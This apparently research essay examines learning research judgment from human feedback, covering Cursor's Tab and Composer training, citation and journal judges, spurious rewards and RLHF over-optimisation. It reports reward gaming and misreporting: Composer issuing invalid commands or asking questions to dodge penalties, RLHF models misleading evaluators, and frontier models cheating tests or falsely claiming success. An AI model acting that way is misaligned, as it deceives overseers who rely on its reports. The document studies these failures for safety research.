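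Approval given before an action runs is an even weaker signal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission for each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step. If so, they express much of their judgment by interrupting, and the actions they don't interrupt may not have been reviewed at all.

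Even when people approve actions one by one, each approval provides little information. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. At that rate, an approval provides log₂(1/0.93), or about 0.1 bits of information, while a refusal provides log₂(1/0.07), or about 3.8 bits. A refusal therefore provides about 37 times as much information as an approval, assuming that the user read both requests.

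Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than judgment. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. A training system that treated every interruption as criticism would penalise Claude for some sessions that had gone well.

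Coding sessions succeed more often when the person steering them has more expertise at the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions and used a model to rate each user's expertise at the task. A session counted as successful only if there was some hard evidence, such as passing tests. Sessions with novices succeeded 15% of the time, and sessions with users rated intermediate or better succeeded 28–33% of the time. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% succeeded with novices and 15% with experts. These figures compare similar tasks in the same month.

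This is some evidence that knowledgeable steering helps, but expertise and success were rated from the same transcripts. The expertise rating depended partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice. There were also no runs without a person for comparison.

### One engineer and 64 agents

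Jarred Sumner's work on Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, shows how much steering can take place without anyone accepting or rejecting a line of code. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how one engineer directed the translation of 535,496 lines in 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

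Sumner first made two large decisions. The port would happen all at once, because a gradual one would require a lot of temporary code. It would also be mechanical, with the new code matching the old as closely as possible and improvements left for later. Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide for the other agents.

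Sumner tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults and a fourth made corrections. The full run still went wrong within about two minutes, because agents in the same folder were undoing one another's changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the agents' instructions to forbid the commands that caused this, and later divided the work among four copies of the project with 16 agents each.

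For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output. When he found a fault, he changed the procedure that had produced it rather than editing the code. At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone could review. Confidence in the result came from agents reviewing one another's work and from Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

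Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked an installed copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun.

A log of accepted and rejected code would contain hardly any of Sumner's judgment. Testing the procedure on three files before the expensive run showed good experimental taste, but it would appear in a log only as an instruction. A model could still imitate such instructions, but each project contains very few of them, while a programmer using Tab might accept thousands of suggestions in the same time.

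### Turning a press of the Tab key into a reward

Cursor's training of its Tab model is the simplest documented case of a company learning from acceptance. The model can offer an edit or stay silent, and the reward has to teach it which to do. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns +1, a rejected one −1 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

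p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The expected reward is positive only if p is above 50%, so a model that maximises its reward will make a suggestion only when acceptance is more likely than rejection. In general, with a reward of a for acceptance and a penalty of b for rejection, the threshold is b/(a + b). Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with rewards of 0.75 and −0.25, which put the threshold at 25%. The next table applies both schemes to three invented suggestions.

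| Suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward, +1 and −1 | Expected reward, +0.75 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the current line | 70% | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Write the rest of the function | 40% | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| Change a different function | 10% | −0.80 | −0.15 |

The two schemes treat the second suggestion differently. Cursor's developers can't determine which is right from acceptance data alone, because they have to decide how harmful it is to break a programmer's concentration with an unwanted suggestion. These simple schemes also give the same reward for finishing a line as for writing a function. The reward Cursor actually uses takes the suggestion's size into account.

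The training method works only on data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

If the 28% is a relative increase and programmers typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700. After training, they would see 790, accept 303 and reject 487. The model learned mainly to withhold suggestions that people didn't want. This modest screening is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model's best suggestions got better.

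The definition of a rejection also matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method in which the software records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It therefore counts a long suggestion as rejected even if the programmer accepts it after reading for eleven seconds.

Rejections also depend on how the software presents a suggestion. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, ran randomised experiments on users of Microsoft's coding assistant. When they stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, without changing the model, dismissals fell by 22%. Their new model alone raised dismissals by 12%. Combined with four interface changes, it lowered them by 10%, although that result could be due to chance given how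 many measures they tested. A company that looked only at dismissals could easily have credited or blamed the model for the effects of the display.

Perhaps for this reason, the Copilot team didn't use acceptance directly as the reward. Instead, a general-purpose language model grades each proposed edit, and the team used recorded acceptances and dismissals to calibrate this grader. Over 24 rounds, an agent compared the grader's verdicts with what users had done, studied the disagreements and rewrote the grader's instructions. The trained model therefore learns users' judgment through written criteria that developers can read and correct.

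User behaviour did not reveal at least one serious fault. An early version of the model tended to put correct code in the wrong place, for example adding a password field just before the email field instead of just after it. An experiment on users showed no significant decline in any of the measures meant to catch such problems. The team discovered the fault by using the model themselves.

### Training agents on live sessions

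Agents are harder to train this way because a session may contain dozens of actions but only a few reactions from the user. Cursor has tried it with its agent, Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. The new version must pass a set of benchmarks before release. The cycle takes about five hours.

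In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. The gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. The agent also responded 10% faster, which might have pleased users even if its work was no better.

Composer learned two ways to game the reward. One was to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Agents read files and run programs by issuing commands in a fixed format, and Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid command, so these failures never counted against the model. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as bad examples.

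The second trick was to ask questions. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the agent's edits, so the agent could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. The same incentive keeps the Tab model silent when programmers are unlikely to accept a suggestion. Cursor wants that from Tab, but an agent that keeps asking questions never finishes the job. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

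Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they need. That is probably true of tricks that affect the user, but both of these tricks exploited the rules for turning a session into a reward, and Cursor's engineers had to find and correct them.

Cursor's more recent training relies heavily on artificial tasks, with 25 times as many for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one kind, the agent has to rebuild a feature missing from a working program, and tests grade the result. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), user feedback still helps Cursor decide which evaluations and training problems to create.

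Most accounts of this kind of training give little detail on what to do with rejected work. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) compares several options. The team, which develops Alibaba's models, divided agent sessions into one stretch per request and labelled each stretch positive, neutral or negative based on the user's reactions. Imitating everything, the simplest option, gave an average score of 41.8% on three coding benchmarks. Leaving out the negative stretches lowered the score to 37.2%, presumably because even a failed attempt contains a lot of competent work. Including them at 80% of the normal weight gave 44.4%, but including them at 50% gave only 35.1%. Half weight oddly did worse than leaving them out, so some of these differences may be noise.

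A better option was to push the model away from the negative stretches. For each stretch, let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model in training is to write it than the original model was, and let z be a running average of r. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula, training increases

σ(β(r − z)) for positive stretches and σ(−β(r − z)) for negative ones

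Here β controls how strongly the model responds to the labels. Positive stretches become more likely than the average and negative ones less likely. The method suits session logs because it doesn't need preference pairs, and a user normally sees only one attempt at each request. It scored highest on all five benchmarks the team used. It reached 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for imitating everything, and 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8%.

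### Local preferences and what is worth building

A model trained on these signals could learn to make fewer mistakes, to suit a particular team, or to judge what is worth building. The evidence so far is mostly about mistakes. When the Qwen Team sorted the reasons for negative labels, 57% were errors in carrying out the work and 21% were misunderstandings of the request.

Local preferences are also easy to learn from acceptance, but they don't transfer well. If one team wants a comment on every function and another wants none, a model trained on both will learn a compromise that suits neither, unless the context shows which team it is working for. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and the Copilot team is adding settings for how often suggestions appear and how large they are. Learning local preferences makes a model more pleasant to work with, but it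 has little to do with research taste.

Judgment about what to build is largely missing from the labels. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions attributes about 70% of planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) to the user, but only 20% of execution decisions. The logs record users' planning decisions as requests. But the reward depends on how well the agent carries out a request, so a model can receive the full reward for building something that nobody needs. METR's maintainers didn't judge the choice of problem either, since every change addressed a fault that the project had already decided to fix.

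A model could learn to imitate programmers' requests, but the logs rarely include the alternatives the programmer considered. Sumner considered rewriting Bun in C++, adopting stricter rules for the existing Zig code, and continuing to fix bugs one at a time. We know about those options because Sumner later wrote an essay about them.

A company is also limited to the sessions its terms allow it to train on. If the organisations with the most demanding reviewers keep their code private, the model will learn from everyone else. Any developer can use public logs, but these have a similar bias. SWE-chat contains only sessions from early adopters who chose to share their work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 of those sessions with 14,789 that programmers had exported to public projects with another tool. The combined collection is large for research but tiny compared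 with a day of Cursor's traffic.

The feedback also arrives too early to show whether something was worth building. The Copilot team checks whether accepted code is still there after 30 seconds and after five minutes, and Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour. Whether the Rust version of Bun was a good idea depends on how often it crashes over the next few years and how easily people can maintain it. A company could label requests by whether anyone still uses the resulting feature a year later, but at Composer's pace of one update every five hours, the model that built the feature would be up to 1,750 versions out of date.

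## Newly learned judgment or judgment the model already had

Training on citations, journal decisions and users' reactions raised scores in most of these studies, but higher scores don't show that the models learned anything new about research. Training may only have got them to use judgment they already had. To find out, Li and Liu would check whether the model could produce the good answer before training, in a realistic number of attempts. This check works for a model that writes proposals but not for one that picks the better of two papers, because a model with no judgment can still guess right half the time.

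Four indirect tests are practical for judges:

| Test | Suggests elicitation | Suggests transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Give the untrained model a better prompt, examples or more time to think | It nearly matches the trained model | It stays far behind |
| Train on a few hundred labels, then on many more | Most of the gain comes early | Accuracy keeps rising |
| Train with random labels or an untrained judge | Much of the gain remains | The gain disappears |
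| Test in fields left out of training | The gain carries over | The gain stays in the original field |

The test on new fields is the weakest, because a general skill the model learned from the labels would also carry over to them.

### Random rewards in mathematics

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models on mathematics problems and replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with worse and worse substitutes. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, before this training.

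| The model earned a reward for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among its own 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned those 21 points from the rewards. The amount of data also hardly mattered, since training on a single problem with its correct answer added 26.0 points.

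The model often reasons by writing Python code that it never runs. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random or other uninformative rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. At those accuracies, going from 65% to 90% would raise overall accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and using code every time would raise it by 11.5. The increase in code use therefore explains at most about half of the gain.

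Random rewards should not push a model in any particular direction, because their effects cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues trace the drift to the training algorithm's cap on each update. Suppose the cap lets a probability rise by a fifth. An option with a probability of 2% stops at 2.4%, but an option at 85% can't reach the cap, because a fifth more would exceed 100%. The cap therefore holds back rare behaviour more than common behaviour, and the model does more of what it already did. Tong and colleagues trained their citation judges with the same algorithm and similar caps.

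These rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. Researchers still disagree about why, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, lists three competing explanations, including the cap. Another, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for, is that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the correct answer changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the gains to the strength of the model, and finds them outside the Qwen family too.

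In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo 2 trained on the same answers with the same random rewards but had different outcomes. Something about the model itself must therefore matter, besides the quality of the answers it trains on. A control with random labels is informative only about the model it was run on, so a study of research taste would need to repeat it for each model family.

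Prompts can have equally large effects. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that irrelevant text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points compared with the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when that model has a few examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training. TASTE gives similar reason for caution about research judgment, because adding a rubric to the prompt raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%.

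### Letting a model label its own data

If a model already has a concept of good work, it might be able to label examples without help. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which uses a pretrained model with no further training to search for a set of labels that fit together.

Suppose the data consists of claims such as "answer A is more helpful than answer B". The algorithm gives random labels to about eight claims. It then picks another claim and asks the model which label it would expect, given all the labels so far. If the new label creates a contradiction, such as A beating B and B beating A, the algorithm tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best. It scores the whole set of labels with

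U = αP − I

where P adds up the log-probability of every label given all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. P is high when each label is easy to guess from the rest, which tends to happen when all of them follow one idea that the model understands. Without the penalty for contradictions, giving every claim the same label could also score well.

The algorithm keeps a new label if it raises U. If the label lowers U by an amount Δ, the algorithm still keeps it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, the algorithm has an 82% chance of keeping a label that lowers U by 2 at the start, and about an 18% chance after 2,000 steps. Keeping some of these labels lets the search recover from a bad start, and the search can also revisit earlier labels. After the search, the model trains on the labels it has produced.

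| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Did a man or a woman write this blog post? | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The outside labels in the first three rows were correct answers. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time, so human labels would have limited the model's accuracy. The last task has no checkable answer and is the closest to research taste. Each of its training labels came from one person, while the test labels were the majority view of four people, so the model may have done better mainly because individual labels are noisy. Wen and colleagues also used the same method to train a reward model for a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet.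 On average, the assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's production human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible. They decided to prefer any poem that mentions the sun, but told the model only to choose the better poem, and its labels were no better than guessing. A model can acquire a preference like this only through labels or an explicit instruction. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason: seeking coherence favours the labels that are simplest to describe under the pretrained model.

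Much of the benefit may be possible without such an elaborate search. According to *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a prompt containing examples with random labels closes 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Examples seem to help largely by letting the model identify the task. This makes the test with a few hundred labels harder to interpret, since an early jump may only mean that the model has identified the task.

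The same post warns that these datasets are unusually favourable, because they have objective answers and no distracting feature that stands out more than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests what happens when there is such a feature. Research proposals have many such features. A model asked to label proposals coherently might sort them by how ambitious they sound, and its labels would still be consistent with one another.

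A few human labels can steer the search towards the intended concept. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) had a model predict how people from different countries would answer survey questions, then supplied the human answers to the four questions the model was least certain about. Accuracy improved substantially for the three countries or groups where it had been worst, and the largest gain was 33%, for Nigeria. Four answers can't contain much information about Nigerian opinion, so the improvement looks like elicitation of knowledge the model already had. If research taste works similarly, experts' time would be best spent labeling the proposals the model is least certain about.

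### A strong model with a weak teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. They had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They scored the student on a scale where 0 is the teacher's performance and 1 is the student's own performance when trained on correct labels. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0. Anthropic later used the same measure for its nine agents' methods.

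When a student model does better than the teacher model that labelled its training data, the extra accuracy comes from what the student already knew. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. Rewarding GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. For the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in a prompt worked about as well as training on many of these tasks.

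The method did much worse on human preferences. Students learning to predict which ChatGPT answer people preferred recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Perhaps the large models had less of this judgment to bring out. But Burns and colleagues also found that students were learning the teacher's mistakes, so the training may have hidden judgment the models already had. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests such reward models on preferences that have shifted from those in their training data, and its title suggests that improvements on familiar preferences may not carry over.

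### The citation judges

The accuracy of Tong and colleagues' judges rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. This looks like transfer, because Donoway and colleagues argue that teaching and elicitation should scale differently with data, and that eliciting a latent ability may take very little of it. But the curve appears to follow each judge through a single training run. A judge trained on more labels had also received more updates, so the slow rise could just mean slow training. Separate judges trained to completion on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 pairs would be better evidence.

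How quickly a model fits its training labels can also be misleading. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Llama fitted wrong answers to mathematics problems nearly as quickly as right ones. The test therefore has to measure accuracy on new questions instead of speed.

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without citation training, compared with 82.7% for the best judge. A model can evidently acquire this judgment in ordinary training, but that doesn't mean the smaller judge already had it. To find out, Tong and colleagues would have needed to try better prompts on the smaller model itself and combine its answers from seeing the papers in both orders.

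The most informative figures come from judges trained only on computer science and tested on physics:

| Physics accuracy | Before training | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 45.3% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 56.2% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 60.3% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 51.8% | 60.6% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |

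Nearly 600,000 pairs of physics papers added almost nothing to the first three models' accuracy on physics, so training didn't teach them physicists' taste in particular. It may have brought out a general sense of which papers get cited, or just made their answers more consistent. For the two Qwen3 models, training on all fields added another 10 to 14 points. This is the best sign of transfer in the study, because training on computer science should have taught consistency about as well. But the full dataset was about ten times as large, so the extra training could also explain the gain.

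The citation results don't settle whether the models learned new judgment or already had it. They suggest that the larger Qwen2.5 models already had it and that the Qwen3 models learned some of it.

### The jump from 31% to 59%

Gong and colleagues' fine-tuned models clearly learned something from journal decisions. Eleven leading models named a management pitch's tier correctly 31% of the time on average, while the best fine-tuned model reached 59%. Changing the prompt helped the leading models only modestly. But part of what the fine-tuned models learned from the labels was where the boundaries between tiers lie.

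Suppose a model's impressions of the pitches in each tier follow a bell curve, and the four curves are equally wide and equally spaced, with neighbours d standard deviations apart. A model that knows exactly where to draw the boundaries then names the right tier with accuracy

1.5Φ(d/2) − 0.5

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Untrained GPT-4.1 picked the better of two pitches 76.0% of the time. If the pairs covered all combinations of tiers equally, d was about 0.63, and the formula gives 44%. After training, it picked the better pitch 84.3% of the time, which implies a d of 0.96 and an accuracy of 53%, close to the 55% it actually achieved.

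Untrained GPT-4.1 scored near the 25% expected from guessing. On these assumptions, about 19 of the 30 points it gained came from learning the boundaries and 11 from ranking the pitches better. Learning the boundaries is transfer, since the model couldn't have known how Gong and colleagues had divided up 19 journals. But it's more like learning that someone likes poems about the sun than acquiring research taste.

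It is harder to tell whether the better ranking comes from newly learned judgment. Models trained on management averaged only 32–38% in the seven other fields, compared with 34% for untrained Gemini 3.1 Pro across all eight. The gain was mostly limited to management, which suggests that the models learned something specific to that field. They may have learned what makes management research good, or just which topics appear in which journals.

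### Writing ideas and predicting experiments

The model that Tong and colleagues trained to write ideas is the clearest case of elicitation, because most of its improvement remained when its judge had no citation training (a win rate of 73.0%, compared with 81.5%). That judge still had preferences, so its rewards weren't random and the writer could have learned some of those preferences. But the judge was much smaller than the writer, so the writer probably learned little from it. The remaining 8.5 points may be transfer from the citation-trained judge.

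Predicting which of two methods will work better is the strongest candidate for transfer. Mule and colleagues' trained 8-billion-parameter model got 77% of pairs right, while GPT-5 without that training got 61%. The labels seem to have taught the small model something that the far more capable GPT-5 lacked, unless the small model had already seen some of the results in pretraining. On citations, by contrast, a leading model matched the judge without special training.

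We can't yet tell whether the improvement in Goel and colleagues' research plans came from newly learned judgment or judgment the model already had. The grader was a copy of the model being trained, so any new information had to come from the checklists it graded with. Training on checklists from unrelated papers would show how much of the improvement came from the original checklists' content and how much from learning to write thorough plans.

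### The missing control

Neither Tong and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues report training the same models on meaningless labels. For the citation judges, this would mean swapping a random half of the labels and changing nothing else. A second run could reward a judge only for choosing the same paper when a pair is shown in both orders, whether or not the choice is correct. If the smaller Qwen3 judge, which rose from 58% to 77%, reached 70% this way, 12 of the 19 points it gained would have required no information about citations. Both runs should include Llama as well as Qwen.

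A model can still learn something from meaningless labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on preference pairs with half the labels swapped, and the models ended up ranking answers by length. Anyone running the control would need to check that the longer abstract in a pair isn't usually the more cited one.

A better control for the journal study would be to assign the 19 management journals to four tiers at random and train a model on those tiers. If the model learned the random tiers nearly as well as the real ones, it would be recognising journals from their topics, and the 59% score would be little evidence of its ability to judge research. Gong and colleagues' best model trained in about an hour on a single chip, so this control would take little computing time.

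## When training on approval teaches a model to look right

Whether training transfers judgment or elicits it, the model moves towards whatever the labels reward. A preference label records what a supervisor approved, and supervisors approve some flawed work. A model trained on their decisions may learn to do sound work, but it may also learn to produce the kinds of flawed work they accept.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 research outputs have a serious flaw, and that a reviewer accepts 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. On average, the reviewer accepts 66.5 sound outputs and 6 flawed ones, so about 8% of the accepted work is flawed. Now suppose that training makes the flaws harder to notice but no rarer, so the reviewer starts accepting 44% of the flawed outputs.

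| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs that the reviewer accepts | 20% | 44% |
| All outputs that the reviewer accepts | 72.5% | 79.7% |
| Accepted work that is flawed | 8.3% | 16.6% |

The supervisor would see the approval rate rise by 7 points and could easily mistake this for progress, even though each approval is now weaker evidence that the output is sound. A sound output used to be 4.75 times as likely as a flawed one to win approval, and now it is about twice as likely. If the approvals become labels for the next round of training, the share of flawed examples among those marked as good will be twice what it was before.

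Training usually removes some flaws as well. If a reviewer accepts 44% of flawed outputs, the model would have to cut its share of flawed outputs from 30% to about 16% just to keep the accepted work as sound as before.

### How flawed work comes to resemble sound work

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

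score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias covers anything that raises the score without improving the work, such as length. Many features reviewers look for start out as real signs of quality. Careful researchers tend to describe their procedure in detail, for example, so a detailed procedure is some evidence of care. Training rewards the detail whether or not the work was careful. If adding detail is easier than fixing the experiment, the model will add it to flawed work too, and the detail will no longer be evidence of care.

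Models used as judges already have such weaknesses. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared pairs of experimental designs that differed by one planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws, and they favored specific, transparent and conventional designs even when those features contained the flaw.

The share of flawed outputs that a reviewer accepts can also rise harmlessly, because the model has improved. In the example, the reviewer rejects 24 of the 30 flawed outputs and accepts 6. If the model learns to do 15 of the rejected 24 properly, 15 flawed outputs remain and the reviewer still accepts 6 of them, which is 40%, up from 20%. Only about 7% of the accepted work is now flawed, slightly less than before. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to compare flawed outputs on the same tasks before and after training.

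### The 2024 experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

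For the questions, the team tried a general reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences and another trained on judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the students' habit of writing a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
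| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The last two columns cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the harmless explanation doesn't work here. The evaluators didn't get lazier either, since they spent at least as much time on the trained model's answers. (The 44% in the opening example is the original 20% plus the 24-point rise in the middle row.)

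However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could only teach the model to sound convincing.

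Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages and the newer Llama 3.1, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But their result suggests this incentive matters much less when a model can win approval by being right. The original experiment is therefore a poor guide to ordinary chatbot training. It may be a better guide to research, where a reviewer often sees only the finished paper, not the records behind it.

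Evidence from newer models is more scattered. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80% and made misleading language more common. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts on one such task. The agents in InnovationEval overstated their results, and Cursor's agent learned to game a reward based on users' reactions. None of these results repeats the comparison with human evaluators, and only those from *Machine Bullshit* and Cursor isolate training on people's reactions as the cause.

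### When the score rises and quality falls

Training against a reward model can improve a model up to a point and then make it worse, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model to produce the labels instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and treated the large model's score as true quality.

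The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality follows

gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection moves the outputs away from what the model would normally produce. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. The gain peaks when d is α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β:

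| Outputs to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

In the earlier selection example, a longer list of ideas never led to a worse choice. That calculation assumed that the judge's errors follow a bell curve and are independent of an idea's quality. Gao and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, true quality must keep rising with the score. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell, so the reward model's errors must have followed some other pattern. For example, the model may have greatly overrated certain unusual outputs, which a longer search is more likely to find.

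The same thing happens with checklists and more recent models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading its answers against checklists. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak. Sonnet makes mistakes too, but a constant bias in its grading couldn't explain why its scores fell while GPT-4o mini's rose.

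Leaving out a random 30–50% of each checklist at every step slowed the decline. On science questions, Sonnet's average score late in training was 57% with half the items left out and 50% with the full checklist. Stopping the original run at its peak of 67.5% would have worked better, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much.

Adding more comparison labels increases the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

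Which comparisons a developer collects may matter more. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward model needs to be accurate mainly among the best outputs, because training concentrates on those outputs. Tong and colleagues' main test left out close pairs, so high accuracy on it is weak evidence that their citation judges can choose between two excellent ideas.

### Delegating research that nobody can easily check

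One widely discussed plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI agents do a growing share of the safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an honesty test shows about how a model will behave once people rely on it. Another is steering a body of research, so their argument also applies to choosing which problems to study.

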